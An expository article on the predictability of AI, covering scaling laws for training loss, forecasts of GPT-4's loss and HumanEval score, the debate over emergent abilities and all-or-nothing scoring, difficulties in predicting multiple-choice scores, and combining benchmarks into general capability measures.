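# How Far AI Capabilities and Their Consequences Can Be Predicted

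## What can be predicted about AI, from training results to social effects

The predictability of artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can know in advance how well AI systems will perform and what effects their use will have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper that proposes the subject as a separate research field, covers everything from whether one system will answer one user's query correctly to where the whole field will stand several years from now. Between these are questions that companies and governments face when they invest or make laws, such as how much a model will gain from ten times the computing power, whether a system that does well on medical examinations will be useful in a clinic, and how many hours a programming assistant will save a software firm. Engineers can calculate some of the answers before they start, but no method has a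 good record of predicting others.

### Models, training and release

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Today's leading models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers set these values by training the model, which means running it on examples, measuring its errors and having an algorithm adjust the parameters to reduce the errors. In the largest stage, pre-training, a language model works through text from across the internet and predicts each next word from the words before it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The total amount of calculation used in training is called the model's training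 compute.

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts its training text, so lower is better. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.30. The training loss is the average over the whole text. It cannot fall to zero, because earlier words never fully determine the next one. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this minimum with a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Even a forecaster who knows the exact odds has an average loss of about 0.61. Nobody knows the precise minimum for human writing.

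Developers then refine the pre-trained model in post-training, such as by rewarding good outputs, and combine it with other software into a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains the model GPT-5. To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, MMLU, tests academic and professional subjects with multiple-choice questions, and random guessing earns 25%. A benchmark score is evidence of a capability, meaning what a model can do with the right prompt and tools. A model can often do much more than it usually does. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

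An AI system is released once people outside its developer can use it. They may get a finished product, or access to the model itself, which they can use to build their own products. The consequences of a release are its effects on users, firms, markets and institutions.

### The thesis of Ganguli and colleagues

The question of which of these things can be predicted from the others took its present form in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a paper by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. They argued that the loss of large generative models, which produce text, images or other content, is highly predictable because it falls in a regular way as developers spend more on training, but that nobody can say ahead of time what a particular model will be able to do, what people will ask of it or what it will produce in reply. The paper breaks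 this thesis down into four features.

Smooth general scaling is the predictable part, and it includes a stronger and a weaker claim. The stronger claim is that loss follows a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates it to compute, data and model size. When developers increase all three together, the measurements lie almost exactly on a straight line across several orders of magnitude on a graph with logarithmic axes. Ganguli and colleagues compare the three to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the yield. The weaker claim is that lower loss tends to go with better performance on many tasks, on average. This correlation is loose, and they present it that way. They add in a footnote that smooth general scaling does not imply smooth scaling on any particular task, and that the tasks researchers usually measure may not be the only ones that matter.

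In abrupt specific scaling, a model's score on one task can stay near the bottom over a wide range of model sizes and then rise steeply, as three-digit addition did in the GPT-3 family. This is hard to predict even though overall loss falls smoothly. "Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" compares this to the weather, which is less predictable from day to day than in seasonal averages because individual data points vary more than broad averages. Suppose that one word in a million of the training text is the answer to a sum, and that the loss on those words drops from 5 to 0 as the model learns to add. The model has gone from useless to perfect at addition, but its overall loss has fallen by only 0.000005, which is too little to notice on a graph.

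The comparison shows that the two patterns can coexist, but it does not explain when or why a jump occurs, which the authors say is unclear. It is also imperfect in a way that matters to forecasters, because temperatures return to the seasonal average after a hot day in April, whereas an ability that appears at a certain model size will usually still be there in the next larger model.

The remaining two features are open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. People can give a model any request in any domain, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody happens to ask. The paper's example is using language models to predict which criminal defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had designed them for. Even for a fixed request, the reply can vary and may be wrong or harmful. Both difficulties remain after training, even when the loss is known exactly.

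Ganguli and colleagues concluded that predictable returns make it less risky to invest in larger models, which speeds up development, but that the models' unpredictable features make it hard for those developers to anticipate the effects of deployment.

All of this was about models of the GPT-3 generation. The paper's typical cases are GPT-3 (175 billion parameters), Google's LaMDA and DeepMind's Gopher. Those models got most of their abilities from pre-training. Bengio and colleagues report that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute when the model is used, which lets it work through intermediate steps before it answers. A forecast of pre-training loss can therefore be as accurate as it was in 2022 and still be less useful for predicting what the finished system can do.

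### Levels of prediction

Five levels of prediction are worth distinguishing, because the contrast between general and specific performance is too coarse to cover everything people try to forecast.

| Level | What the forecaster predicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Average error in predicting text | The loss of a model with ten times the compute |
| One task | The score on a single test | The share of problems solved on a mathematics benchmark |
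| Average over many tasks | Overall standing across benchmarks | The general capability score of the best model in two years |
| Open-ended work | Success at work that nobody has turned into a test | Whether an AI agent can maintain a firm's software for a month |
| Consequences | Effects on people and institutions after release | Hours saved, jobs lost, changes in how students learn |

These predictions are ordered by scope, but difficulty does not rise evenly with scope. An average over many tasks is often easier to forecast than any one of them, for the reason given in the weather comparison. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for example, combines many benchmarks into one score per model, finds that the best models have gained about 0.55 units a year, and extends that trend to October 2028. However, a unit on this scale does not translate directly into work a model can do, so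 a forecaster who wants to know whether a model can do a given job still has to look at the specific tasks involved.

Average performance can be a poor guide to how a system will do in a particular case. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with an average performance of 62.5%. Car A does worse as roads get more winding, and car B does worse as fog thickens, so a passenger can predict the result of a trip well by knowing the road for car A or the fog for car B. For cars C and D, the passenger needs to know both. The failures of cars E and F follow no simple pattern in either. A benchmark average would not distinguish the six cars, but an owner who knew car A's pattern could use it safely by keeping it off winding roads.

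The paper turns this into a definition. Let v be the outcome that matters, such as a safe arrival, and let p be a forecaster's probabilities for it, given everything known so far. A scoring rule S(p, v) penalises the forecast according to how far it was from what happened; for a yes-or-no outcome it can be the squared difference between the probability and the result. Unpredictability is then

Q = min E[S(p, v)],

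the lowest expected penalty that any forecasting method within a given budget of data and computation can reach. Two things follow. Predictability is relative to the means of prediction, so an outcome that looks random today may become forecastable when someone finds the right variable. And it is no virtue by itself: a system that always fails has an unpredictability of zero.

### Inference forward, across and outward

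Rapidly rising scores on programming benchmarks might lead a forecaster to predict that AI will put most programmers out of work within three years. This prediction rests on three inferences. The forward inference, from existing models to larger or later ones, is that scores will keep rising. The inference across, from tested to untested tasks, is that a model with those scores will be able to do programmers' daily work. The outward inference, from what a model can do to the effects of its release, is that firms will buy it, reorganise around it and dismiss their staff. Each inference may hold while the next fails. If the forecaster gives each one an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, the whole prediction has a 51% chance.

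Predicting a larger model is easy to confuse with predicting a later one. The first means extrapolating from compute with the training method held fixed, while the second means extrapolating a trend over time, which combines the effects of everything that changed in the meantime. According to Bengio and colleagues, training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six a year. A trend over time continues only if the changes behind it continue or something else makes up for them.

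Outsiders often have little choice but to base forecasts on calendar time. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) assembled public records on 62 AI systems. Of these, 43 had an estimate of training compute and 26 had a measured time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes in half of attempts. Only seven systems had both. Most of the closed systems lacked a compute estimate, and none of the systems with downloadable parameters had a time horizon. Although the sample does not cover every AI system, the gap results from what developers choose to publish.

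Costa also models a score as a function of the model's underlying ability, the version of the test, the prompting method, the compute allowed at the time of use and the procedure for judging answers, plus random error. A forecast of next year's score assumes that the testing conditions stay comparable. When testers revise the benchmark or allow more attempts, the trend in scores can change without any change in the models.

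Inference from one setting to another does not always involve the future. A hospital may want to know whether a model already on sale will work on its own patient records, and trend lines cannot help it find out. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between performance in controlled tests and usefulness in practice. In their example, a model's 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark does not imply that it can build working software applications.

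AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities because they also depend on decisions by regulators, competitors and voters, about which forecasters have less evidence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the path from capabilities to social effects into four stages: new methods and capabilities, products, early adoption, and the adaptation of habits and organisations to the technology. A language model belongs to the first stage and a code editor with built-in AI to the second. He argues that tests of the model do not show whether the product is useful. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviewed a well-known 2021 forecast of the world in 2026 and judged that its technical claims had held up while most of its political and cultural claims had not. This is a single forecast, chosen because it was famous, so it illustrates the difference but is weak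 evidence of its size.

A forecaster can also misjudge AI capabilities but correctly predict their consequences. Todd (2026) scored his own predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that he had badly underestimated progress on mathematics and coding benchmarks. But he was right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by the autumn of 2026.

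### Who disagrees about what

Todd is one of the forecasters who extrapolate trends and think the main error of recent years was to distrust them. Much of their evidence comes from the evaluation organisation METR, whose *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on abilities relevant to AI research and growing difficulty in measuring it. Sceptics about measurement doubt that the scores stand for what matters. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, contends that figures from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks in real work than the extrapolations imply. Others expect slow diffusion, the gradual spread of a technology through products, organisations and habits, whatever the benchmarks show. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor hold this view and share the doubts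 about measurement. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by the two of them and the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. Little of their disagreement concerned test scores, since both sides expected AI systems to match or exceed human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They differed over how far such scores overstate usefulness in real work, and over whether capability or adoption sets the pace of change.

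## Predicting the score on a single task from the size of the training run

A company that wants to train a very large model can usually afford to do it only once, so its engineers first train a series of much smaller models, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the planned size. This method forecasts training loss well but has a mixed record on test scores, and researchers have spent several years working out why.

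### The scaling law for loss

The straight line that loss follows on logarithmic axes is only an approximation. The more exact formula adds a constant:

L(C) = E + λC^(−η)

Here C is training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. E is the irreducible loss, the minimum that would remain with unlimited compute. The second term is the reducible loss. Researchers estimate E and the constants λ and η from small models. Each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the reducible loss by the same factor, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

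Suppose that three small models, trained with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP, reach losses of 2.80, 2.60 and 2.44 (the numbers are invented). The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 80% as much. If every later reduction is again 80% of the one before, the next three are 0.128, 0.102 and 0.082, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP should have a loss of 2.13. All the reductions beyond 10^21 FLOP add up to 0.64, so E is 1.80.

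Suppose the middle model had come out at 2.61 because its engineers chose slightly worse settings. The two gains become 0.19 and 0.17, the ratio between them rises to 0.89, and the forecast drops to 2.03. An error of 0.01 in one small run has moved the forecast by 0.10, about a third of the improvement the forecaster was trying to predict. Real forecasts use more than three runs, so an error in one of them has less effect.

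*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, 2024) tested how far such forecasts can reach. The researchers trained 104 models with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and predicted the loss of two of them to within 0.7% from runs that used a three-hundredth of the compute. One of the two was over-trained, meaning it was fairly small and learned from far more text than would give the lowest loss for the same compute. Developers over-train because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Over-training changes λ but hardly affects η, so the same formula still works once it includes the ratio of training text to parameters. The formula worked less well when the type of text changed. For models trained on English web pages, predictions of the loss on program code were often far off, although predictions for German were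 reliable.

Experiments on small models need little compute, but small models are hard to train well. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models of up to 268 million. The choice of hyperparameters mattered most. These are the settings that engineers fix before training, such as how large a correction the algorithm makes after each error. When the researchers tried only four combinations of settings at each size, they could see no law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but extrapolated poorly, and it was accurate only with 256. Good settings are rarer for small models. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The researchers warn that even after this much tuning, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

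Mistakes of this kind have wasted training compute. The two most influential studies of scaling laws gave contradictory advice on how to use a larger compute budget. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that the number of parameters should grow much faster than the amount of training text, while Hoffmann and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the two should grow at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues note that the 2020 advice left early language models under-trained, and that later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method that mostly affect small models.

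### The forecasts for GPT-4

The best-known use of the method is OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's final loss. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), engineers made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any results from the run itself. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training text. GPT-4's final loss was very close to the forecast. Outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, data or compute.

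OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a benchmark of programming problems that ask for short Python functions. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The engineers assumed that the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute, and fitted this curve to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered their forecasts before GPT-4's training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

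Two choices made this forecast easier. The engineers used the logarithm of the success rate, which makes it easy to see an improvement from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred that would barely show on a graph of percentages. They also restricted the formula to problems that every model in the series could solve at least once, given enough attempts, because a forecaster has nothing to extrapolate if the small models never solve a problem.

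### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The scaling law covers only pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, developers have a model attempt tasks and adjust its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The law's constants were fitted to text prediction, so they cannot be used to predict how quickly the success rate on those tasks improves. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that developers can shift test scores substantially in post-training without changing pre-training compute. This mattered less in 2023, at least for exams. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after reinforcement learning, which at that time rewarded answers that people preferred.

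A model's score can also depend on how long it thinks before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) tested GPT-5 on multiplication problems, counting an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right. The model got 14.2% right at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal setting. Both scores came from the same trained model, so a formula that uses only training compute could not have predicted both.

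Some uses of extra compute do follow a simple law. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modelled the chance that at least one of several attempts at a programming problem succeeds, as a function of training compute and the number of attempts. On runs they had left out of the fit, their average error was about 8% of the true value. But making many separate attempts is much simpler than reasoning at length before a single answer, and the researchers studied only pre-trained models.

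### Three-digit addition and emergent abilities

Scores can jump with little warning even in pre-training, as GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show. Ganguli and colleagues report that versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the version with 13 billion reached 8% and the full model, with 175 billion, reached 80%. (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the original GPT-3 paper, gives the last figure as 80.2%.) A forecaster who had only the results for models below 6 billion parameters would have predicted that larger models would also score near zero.

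*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The examples include arithmetic, unscrambling words and the MMLU benchmark, as well as techniques that help only large models. For example, asking a model to write out intermediate steps beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more (roughly 100 billion parameters).

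A score that stays flat as models grow can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later scored well above chance at 540 billion parameters without the design changes they had proposed.

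The size at which an ability appears varies with the model and how it is trained. Wei and colleagues stressed this, and in their data accuracy on arithmetic starts to rise sharply at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in Google's LaMDA. Better training has since lowered the threshold considerably. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters get between 98.5% and 100% of simple additions right. A forecast that an ability needs a model of a given size therefore goes out of date as training data and methods improve.

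### All-or-nothing scoring

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued instead, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported in 2024 that when the three researchers scored addition by the number of correct digits, the improvement with size looked gradual.

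For example, if a task has k steps that must all be right, and the model gets each step right independently with probability p, it gets the whole task right with probability p^k.

| Accuracy per step | Score with 1 step | Score with 4 steps | Score with 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| 80% | 80% | 41% | 11% |
| 90% | 90% | 66% | 35% |
| 95% | 95% | 81% | 60% |
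| 99% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

When accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80%, the ten-step score rises by only 11 points. When accuracy rises from 80% to 99%, the score rises by 80 points. The loss on a step is −log p, where p is the accuracy per step, so the score on a task of k steps is e^(−k × loss). A smooth fall in loss therefore produces a long flat stretch in the score, followed by a steep climb.

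The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate accuracy per digit from GPT-3's scores. If an answer consists of four independent digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to accuracies per digit of 32%, 53% and 95%. Digits are not fully independent, since one carrying mistake can make two digits wrong, but the calculation gives a rough idea of how much of the jump is due to the scoring method. The smaller models were already getting some digits right, so a forecaster who had measured accuracy per digit would have seen progress.

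Small tests can hide progress too. A model that solves one problem in a thousand has an 82% chance of scoring zero on a test of 200 problems, the same score as a model with no ability. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that any pass mark can turn a smooth improvement into a jump. If a model's underlying quality rises gradually but the test counts only results above the pass mark, the score will change fastest as the typical result crosses that mark.

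This reply does not explain why accuracy per step rises, and a forecaster would still need to know when it will. Wei and colleagues had considered the objection in 2022 and granted that exact-match scoring can make gradual progress look like a jump. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers was already improving in small models whose scores were flat, but they could not use this to predict the model size at which the scores would rise sharply. They called the scoring explanation incomplete at best, because jumps also occur on classification tasks, where the model picks one of a few labels and there are no per-step accuracies to multiply.

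Some jumps also remain when the metric changes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes results in which researchers trained the same model several times from different random starting points, and the scores fell into two separate groups, one for runs that had learned the task and one for runs that had not. A forecaster can then at best give the probability that a single run of a certain size will learn the task.

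For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is also the right one. An accountant can't use a total with only three of its four digits correct. Per-digit accuracy is a useful early sign of improvement, but someone who relies on the model needs a forecast of whether the whole answer will be right. The table shows how sensitive that forecast is to small errors in predicted accuracy. On a ten-step task, a forecaster who predicts 95% accuracy per step will expect a score of about 60%, but if the true accuracy is 90%, the score will be about 35%.

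### From probabilities to multiple-choice scores

Scores on multiple-choice tests are also hard to predict, even though these tests have no chain of steps. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025) studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* After each stage of calculating a score, they measured how strongly the result for each question correlated with training compute across the models in a family.

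The calculation starts from the log-likelihood of the correct answer, which is the logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer as a continuation of the question. Log-likelihood is closely related to training loss and correlates well with compute. On ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. Converting the logarithm back into a probability doesn't change the order of the models, so a rank correlation stays the same.

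The correlation with compute begins to weaken at the next stage. A language model assigns probability to every possible continuation, and most continuations are not among the listed answers. The tester therefore keeps only the probabilities of the listed answers and rescales them to add up to one. After this, only about 40% of the ARC-Challenge questions still had a correlation above 0.75. The tester then marks a question right if the correct answer has the highest probability and wrong otherwise, which weakens the correlation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

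Rescaling does so much harm because it brings in the wrong answers. An invented question with four options shows how a model can improve and lose the point:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer 1 | Wrong answer 2 | Wrong answer 3 | Share of correct answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 50% | Right |
| Larger model | 0.030 | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.004 | 37.5% | Wrong |

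The larger model gives the correct answer 50% more probability, as expected from a scaling law. But it has also learned that the first wrong answer is plausible, and it now gives that answer the highest probability. To predict the score, a forecaster therefore needs to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one. This might be possible, because Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tend to rise together as compute increases. But for a given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

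The researchers argue that such accidents do not cancel out even over a benchmark of a thousand questions, because a shift of probability from one wrong answer to another matters only if one of them is close to overtaking the right answer. The average probability of wrong answers across the benchmark is therefore of little help in predicting the score.

These findings also qualify the argument of the 2023 paper, which shares its first author and two others with the later paper. The Brier score, a popular smooth alternative to right-or-wrong marking, measures how far the model's probabilities for the options are from certainty in the correct one. A smooth metric can remove an apparent jump, but the Brier score did not restore the link with compute, because it too depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers.

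### How often task scores follow a simple law

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) plotted score against loss for each of the 46 tasks that Gadre and colleagues had used. Scores on only 18 tasks, or 39%, improved smoothly enough for a simple formula to describe them. On the other 28, scores rose and then fell, got worse throughout, jumped late, fluctuated heavily or showed no trend.

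The 39% figure is specific to these tasks and these models, the largest of which had 6.9 billion parameters. A task that is too hard for every model in the series will show no trend, but it might follow a neat curve in a series of larger models. More worrying for forecasters, the pattern changed between two studies that trained models on some of the same text and gave them the same tests. On CommonsenseQA, scores went up and down as loss fell in one study but followed a clean law in the other. The studies differed in details such as model architecture, prompt wording and the number of answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

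Even the choice of text for measuring loss can reverse a conclusion. To compare models trained on different collections of web text, researchers must measure their loss on the same sample. Lourie, Hu and Cho found that on CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching that sample from web text to program code changed which of two collections looked better.

Scores on some tasks get worse as models grow, which is called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to collect such tasks. In one of them, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. OpenAI showed that its smaller models did worse on this task as they grew, but that GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore have wrongly predicted a lower score for GPT-4. The same report that described OpenAI's successful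 forecasts cited the competition's tasks as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

### Forecasts that go through loss and forecasts that skip it

Because compute predicts loss so well, many researchers forecast a score in two steps, from compute to loss and then from loss to the score. There is good evidence that loss and capability are linked. Lourie and colleagues cite research in which models trained on the same data had equal capabilities when their loss was equal, across different sizes, settings and architectures. The link is weaker when the training data differ, and *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a finding that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks. Even where loss determines the score, a forecaster has to know the shape of the curve connecting them beyond the range of existing models.

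For that second step, Gadre and colleagues used the formula

error rate = ε − c × e^(−γL),

with constants ε, c and γ that they fitted to small models. As loss L falls, the error rate falls with it, slowly at first and then faster. Others use a logistic curve, an S-shape that runs from the level of guessing to a ceiling.

Krajewski and colleagues, at Apple, argued that the detour through loss does more harm than good. They trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters, and fitted a law that connects compute directly with the share Q of correct answers:

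−log Q = A / C^α

Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled scores on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. If a score rises from 30% to 45% with ten times the compute, −log Q falls by about a third, from 1.20 to 0.80. Another tenfold increase should bring it to 0.53, which is a score of 59%. OpenAI had assumed the same kind of relationship for HumanEval. The relationship also follows from the p^k argument if the loss on each step shrinks towards zero as a power of compute, although Krajewski and colleagues proposed it only as a formula that fits the data.

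They then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times more compute than any in the fit. In their comparison of methods, the direct law was off by 2.0% of the true score on average, while two versions of the two-step method were off by 6.4% and 6.7%. The two-step curves often fitted the small models better but extrapolated worse, and the researchers attributed this to errors in the first step growing in the second. In a separate list of results for all twelve benchmarks, the direct law had a higher average error of 4.7%, with individual errors ranging from 0.6% on a set of science questions to 13% on a programming test. OpenAI had extrapolated much further, across a thousandfold gap in compute.

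Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to make the forecast instead of using a formula. The network takes a model's scores from the first fifth of a training run, together with the loss on each of 256,000 words rather than a single average, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points. Logistic curves had an average error of 3.56 points even though the researchers gave them the true loss at every later stage, so a perfect forecast of loss would not have removed that error on these tasks.

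Much of the network's advantage came from having the model's earlier scores on the task. A version given only those scores, with no data on loss, beat the logistic curve on nine of the ten benchmarks for which the researchers list results. Averaging the loss also seems to discard useful information, since two models can reach the same average with different strengths.

The logistic curves had the largest errors on model families that differed in training data, size and architecture from those in the fit. These errors were about four times as large as for a repeat run of a familiar model. The neural network handled such changes better. But its task was easier than OpenAI's in one respect, because it forecast the later part of a run from early scores, which a company doesn't have when it is deciding whether to pay for a run.

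All the successful forecasts of scores relied on small models that could already do the task a little. OpenAI used only problems that every model solved at least once. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law only to scores at least five points above guessing, and they report that it becomes reliable only beyond an amount of compute that varies by task. Gadre and colleagues chose tasks on which at least one model with 154 million parameters had beaten chance by ten points. These methods can predict how fast an ability will grow once models show it, but they give no date or size for an ability that no existing model shows, which is the case that worried Ganguli and colleagues.

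### Why averages are easier

Gadre and colleagues also compared forecasts for single tasks with forecasts for an average of 17 tasks, using models of 6.9 billion parameters trained on three different collections of text. If the errors on different tasks were independent and of similar size, the error of the average should be smaller by a factor of the square root of 17, or about 4.1. The third column below shows the typical error on the four single tasks they reported, divided by that factor.

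| Training text | Error on four single tasks | Expected for 17 tasks if errors were independent | Actual error on the 17-task average |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 15% to 80% | About 11% | 0.14% |
| RedPajama | 5% to 26% | About 4% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 2% to 82% | About 11% | 2.94% |

The prediction errors for the averages were much smaller than they would be if the errors on single tasks were independent. One reason is that the researchers fitted a curve directly to the average. A task that improves early and a task that improves late both depart from the formula, but their departures largely cancel in the average before the curve is fitted. The comparison is also rough, because one of the four single tasks was not among the 17, and another, HellaSwag, has the largest error in every row.

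Luck probably helped too, since the same method missed the average by 3.6% for a smaller, over-trained model. When the researchers removed the model that took the most compute to train from those used for the second step, one with 1.4 billion parameters, the error for RedPajama rose from 0.05% to 10.64%. A careful forecaster would expect to miss such an average by a few per cent.

This success is compatible with the finding that the effect of the wrong answers does not cancel out, however many questions a test contains. That effect was a problem for Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues because they tried to derive a score from the probability of the correct answer. Gadre and colleagues instead fitted the final error rates, which already include the effect. Their forecast works if the effect changes smoothly with scale, which is more likely for an average over many tasks.

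Averaging cannot remove errors that all tasks share. If a developer switches to better training data after the forecaster has fitted the curve, most scores will come out higher than predicted, and adding more tasks will not help. General capability indices, which combine many benchmarks into one number, have the same weakness. With n tasks, a typical error of σ on each and a correlation of ρ between the errors on any two, the typical error of the average is

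σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

If 17 tasks each have an error of 10 points and the errors are independent, the error in their average is 2.4 points. A correlation of only 0.1 between the errors raises this to 3.9 points, and adding more tasks cannot bring it below 3.2.

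## Combining many benchmarks into one measure of general capability

Gadre and colleagues could average 17 tasks because they had run their models on all of them. Nobody has a complete set of scores like this for the models that companies release. Developers report scores on whichever benchmarks are current, and testers stop running a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything right, so many pairs of models have no test in common. A measure of general capability that covers several years therefore has to combine scores from different tests, which is possible because the scores are closely related.

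### Why scores rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) compared 96 versions of leading models on twelve benchmarks. These ranged from graduate-level science questions to banking tasks for AI agents, which use software tools to carry out a task in many steps. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Human test scores show the same pattern, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence to explain it.

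AI benchmark scores could be correlated for at least two reasons. Models may have one underlying ability that every test draws on, or several separate abilities that improve at the same time because newer models have more compute, better data and more post-training. Zhu points out that strong correlations fit both explanations. The difference matters to forecasters because separate abilities could stop improving together if developers focused on just one.

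The usual way to extract a common factor is principal component analysis. The researcher makes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescales the columns so that they all have the same average and spread. A computer then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component, and it works much like an overall grade. If p benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, its share of the total variation is

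(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

If twelve benchmarks were unrelated, the first principal component would account for 8% of the variation in their scores. With a correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks, it accounts for 81%, close to the 79.4% that Zhu measured. Factor analysis, a related method, describes only the variation that benchmarks have in common, after setting aside what is specific to each one, such as measurement noise.

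### Observational scaling laws

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used this common factor to make forecasts. They collected scores on eight standard benchmarks for 77 publicly available models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes that a developer trained in the same way. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming.

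Their method links compute to scores through this capability measure, S. With a single component, it consists of two equations:

S = θ log C + ν

log-odds of the score = βS + α

C is training compute, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. The constants θ and ν are specific to each model family and describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability. The constants β and α are specific to each benchmark and are the same for every family. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an ordinary scaling law for one family, in which the score's log-odds rise linearly with log C. A researcher who fits that law directly usually has only three to five models. If β and α are shared, researchers can estimate them using models from all the families, without training new models or knowing how much compute the existing ones used.

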